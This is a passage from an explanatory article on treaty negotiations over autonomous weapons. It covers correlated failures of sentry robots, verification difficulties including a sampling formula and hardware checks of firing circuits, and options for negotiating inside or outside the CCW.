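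Critics worry that a machine's mistake could set off fighting that nobody intended. Human guards make mistakes too, but usually one at a time. Suppose each of 100 guards has an independent 1% chance of wrongly opening fire on a foggy night. On average, one of them will. If 100 robots run the same software instead, and there is a 1% chance that the fog triggers a fault they all share, the average is still one mistaken robot per night, but all 100 fire together on about one foggy night in 100 and none fires on the others. Officers can explain a single shot by telephone, but a hundred guns firing along the border would look like the start of a war.

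A weapon's range limits the damage it can do. The demarcation line runs down the middle of the DMZ, about 2 km from either edge. The SGR-A1 has a reported range of 800 metres, so one at the southern edge could not hit anyone on the North Korean side. But a drone that searches for radars could attack a radar its senders didn't know about, perhaps one belonging to a country outside the conflict.

Weapons that people aim can also cause such crises, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade did. A government that has been hit by mistake has to judge the attacker's intentions, and it may find it no easier to believe that software chose the target than that a map was wrong.

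### Spread to armed groups

Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of them, according to Anews. A ban would help if those groups mainly bought or stole the weapons from armies, because fewer armies would have them. It would do less against groups that build their own. The computers in Russia's Molniyas are commercial products, and anyone with the recognition software can copy it.

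A treaty could give police and customs officers grounds to act against people who sell the parts or write the code, but it would have to define the forbidden weapon precisely enough for a court to recognise it. Velez-Green objects that states which ignore agreements would build the weapons anyway, but laws against murder are also worth having even though some people break them.

### Could anyone check?

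Inspectors under older arms treaties count weapons such as missiles and stockpiled mines. Autonomy is harder to count because, as ynet explains, it is software inside drones, cruise missiles and gun turrets that armies already own.

Sampling shows the difficulty. If a share q of an army's turrets runs forbidden software, inspectors who examine n turrets at random find at least one with probability

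P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 10% and n at 20, inspectors succeed 88% of the time, which would discourage most cheating. But the formula holds only if the software is still installed when they arrive. If soldiers can delete it before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards, the chance of success falls to zero, however many turrets the inspectors open.

Reading the source code wouldn't solve this problem, and some governments won't allow it. Turkey formally stated that nothing in the September report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

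Inspectors would do better to look for physical differences. They can confirm that a basic Geran doesn't search for targets by checking that it has no camera. A turret needs its camera even when a guard approves every shot, so they would have to examine its firing circuit. If the current that fires the gun must pass through a switch on the guard's desk, a software update can't make the gun fire without the guard. Soldiers could rewire the gun, but that would take longer than changing a setting, and they would have to do it turret by turret. There is no equally simple test for drones that carry cameras, since they may need the camera only to navigate.

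Code recovered from a drone's wreckage can provide evidence after an attack, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but Russia could easily encrypt the code in future drones. A sentry robot's log would be better evidence if the army kept it and let outsiders see it.

Poor verification is a reason to expect cheating, but it is not a decisive objection to a treaty. Most of the laws of war have no inspection system, including the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. Rules can still affect what armies buy, what companies advertise and what officers are willing to order. The United States proposed that states exchange information about their national practice, which would add a little transparency, though each government would be describing its own conduct.

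### Routes around the veto

States could try to get past the deadlock within the CCW by using Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority agrees, currently at least 65 parties, the UN Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots explains. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough. But the conference would have to adopt any protocol the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus. States could therefore use Article 8 to start negotiations over Russia's objection, but they might be unable to adopt a protocol.

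The other way is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. When the CCW could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, Norway started separate talks in February 2007. States that wanted a ban adopted a treaty in May 2008. No opponent could veto it, so it was stronger than anything the CCW would have produced. However, the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine never joined, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in the war in Ukraine.

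At the preparatory meeting, Singapore argued against repeating this. It said a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed out. South Africa wanted negotiations but also opposed moving them elsewhere, because rival forums could deepen the divisions. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, disagrees, calling the CCW process "a dead end" in Computer Weekly. He adds that a treaty wouldn't stop its members from developing defences against autonomous weapons, which partly answers the worry about disarming alone.

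Singapore's objection also applies to the CCW. Parties to the convention choose which protocols to accept, so Russia could have let a binding protocol pass and then declined to join it. Instead, it argued over a single verb until half past three in the morning, which suggests it expected a treaty to have some effect even on states that didn't join, perhaps through public pressure or the behaviour of their suppliers.

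A treaty made outside the Geneva talks would probably put less pressure on states than the cluster munitions treaty did. Unexploded bomblets lie in fields for years, where anyone can photograph them. A drone that selected its own target leaves the same crater as one that flew to coordinates, so the state that launched it can say that a person chose the target, and campaigners will often be unable to disprove this. The treaty would have most effect on governments that care about their reputation and on the companies that sell to them. DODAAM added its approval mode because buyers asked for safeguards, and a treaty might lead more of them to ask for a turret that cannot fire without human approval.
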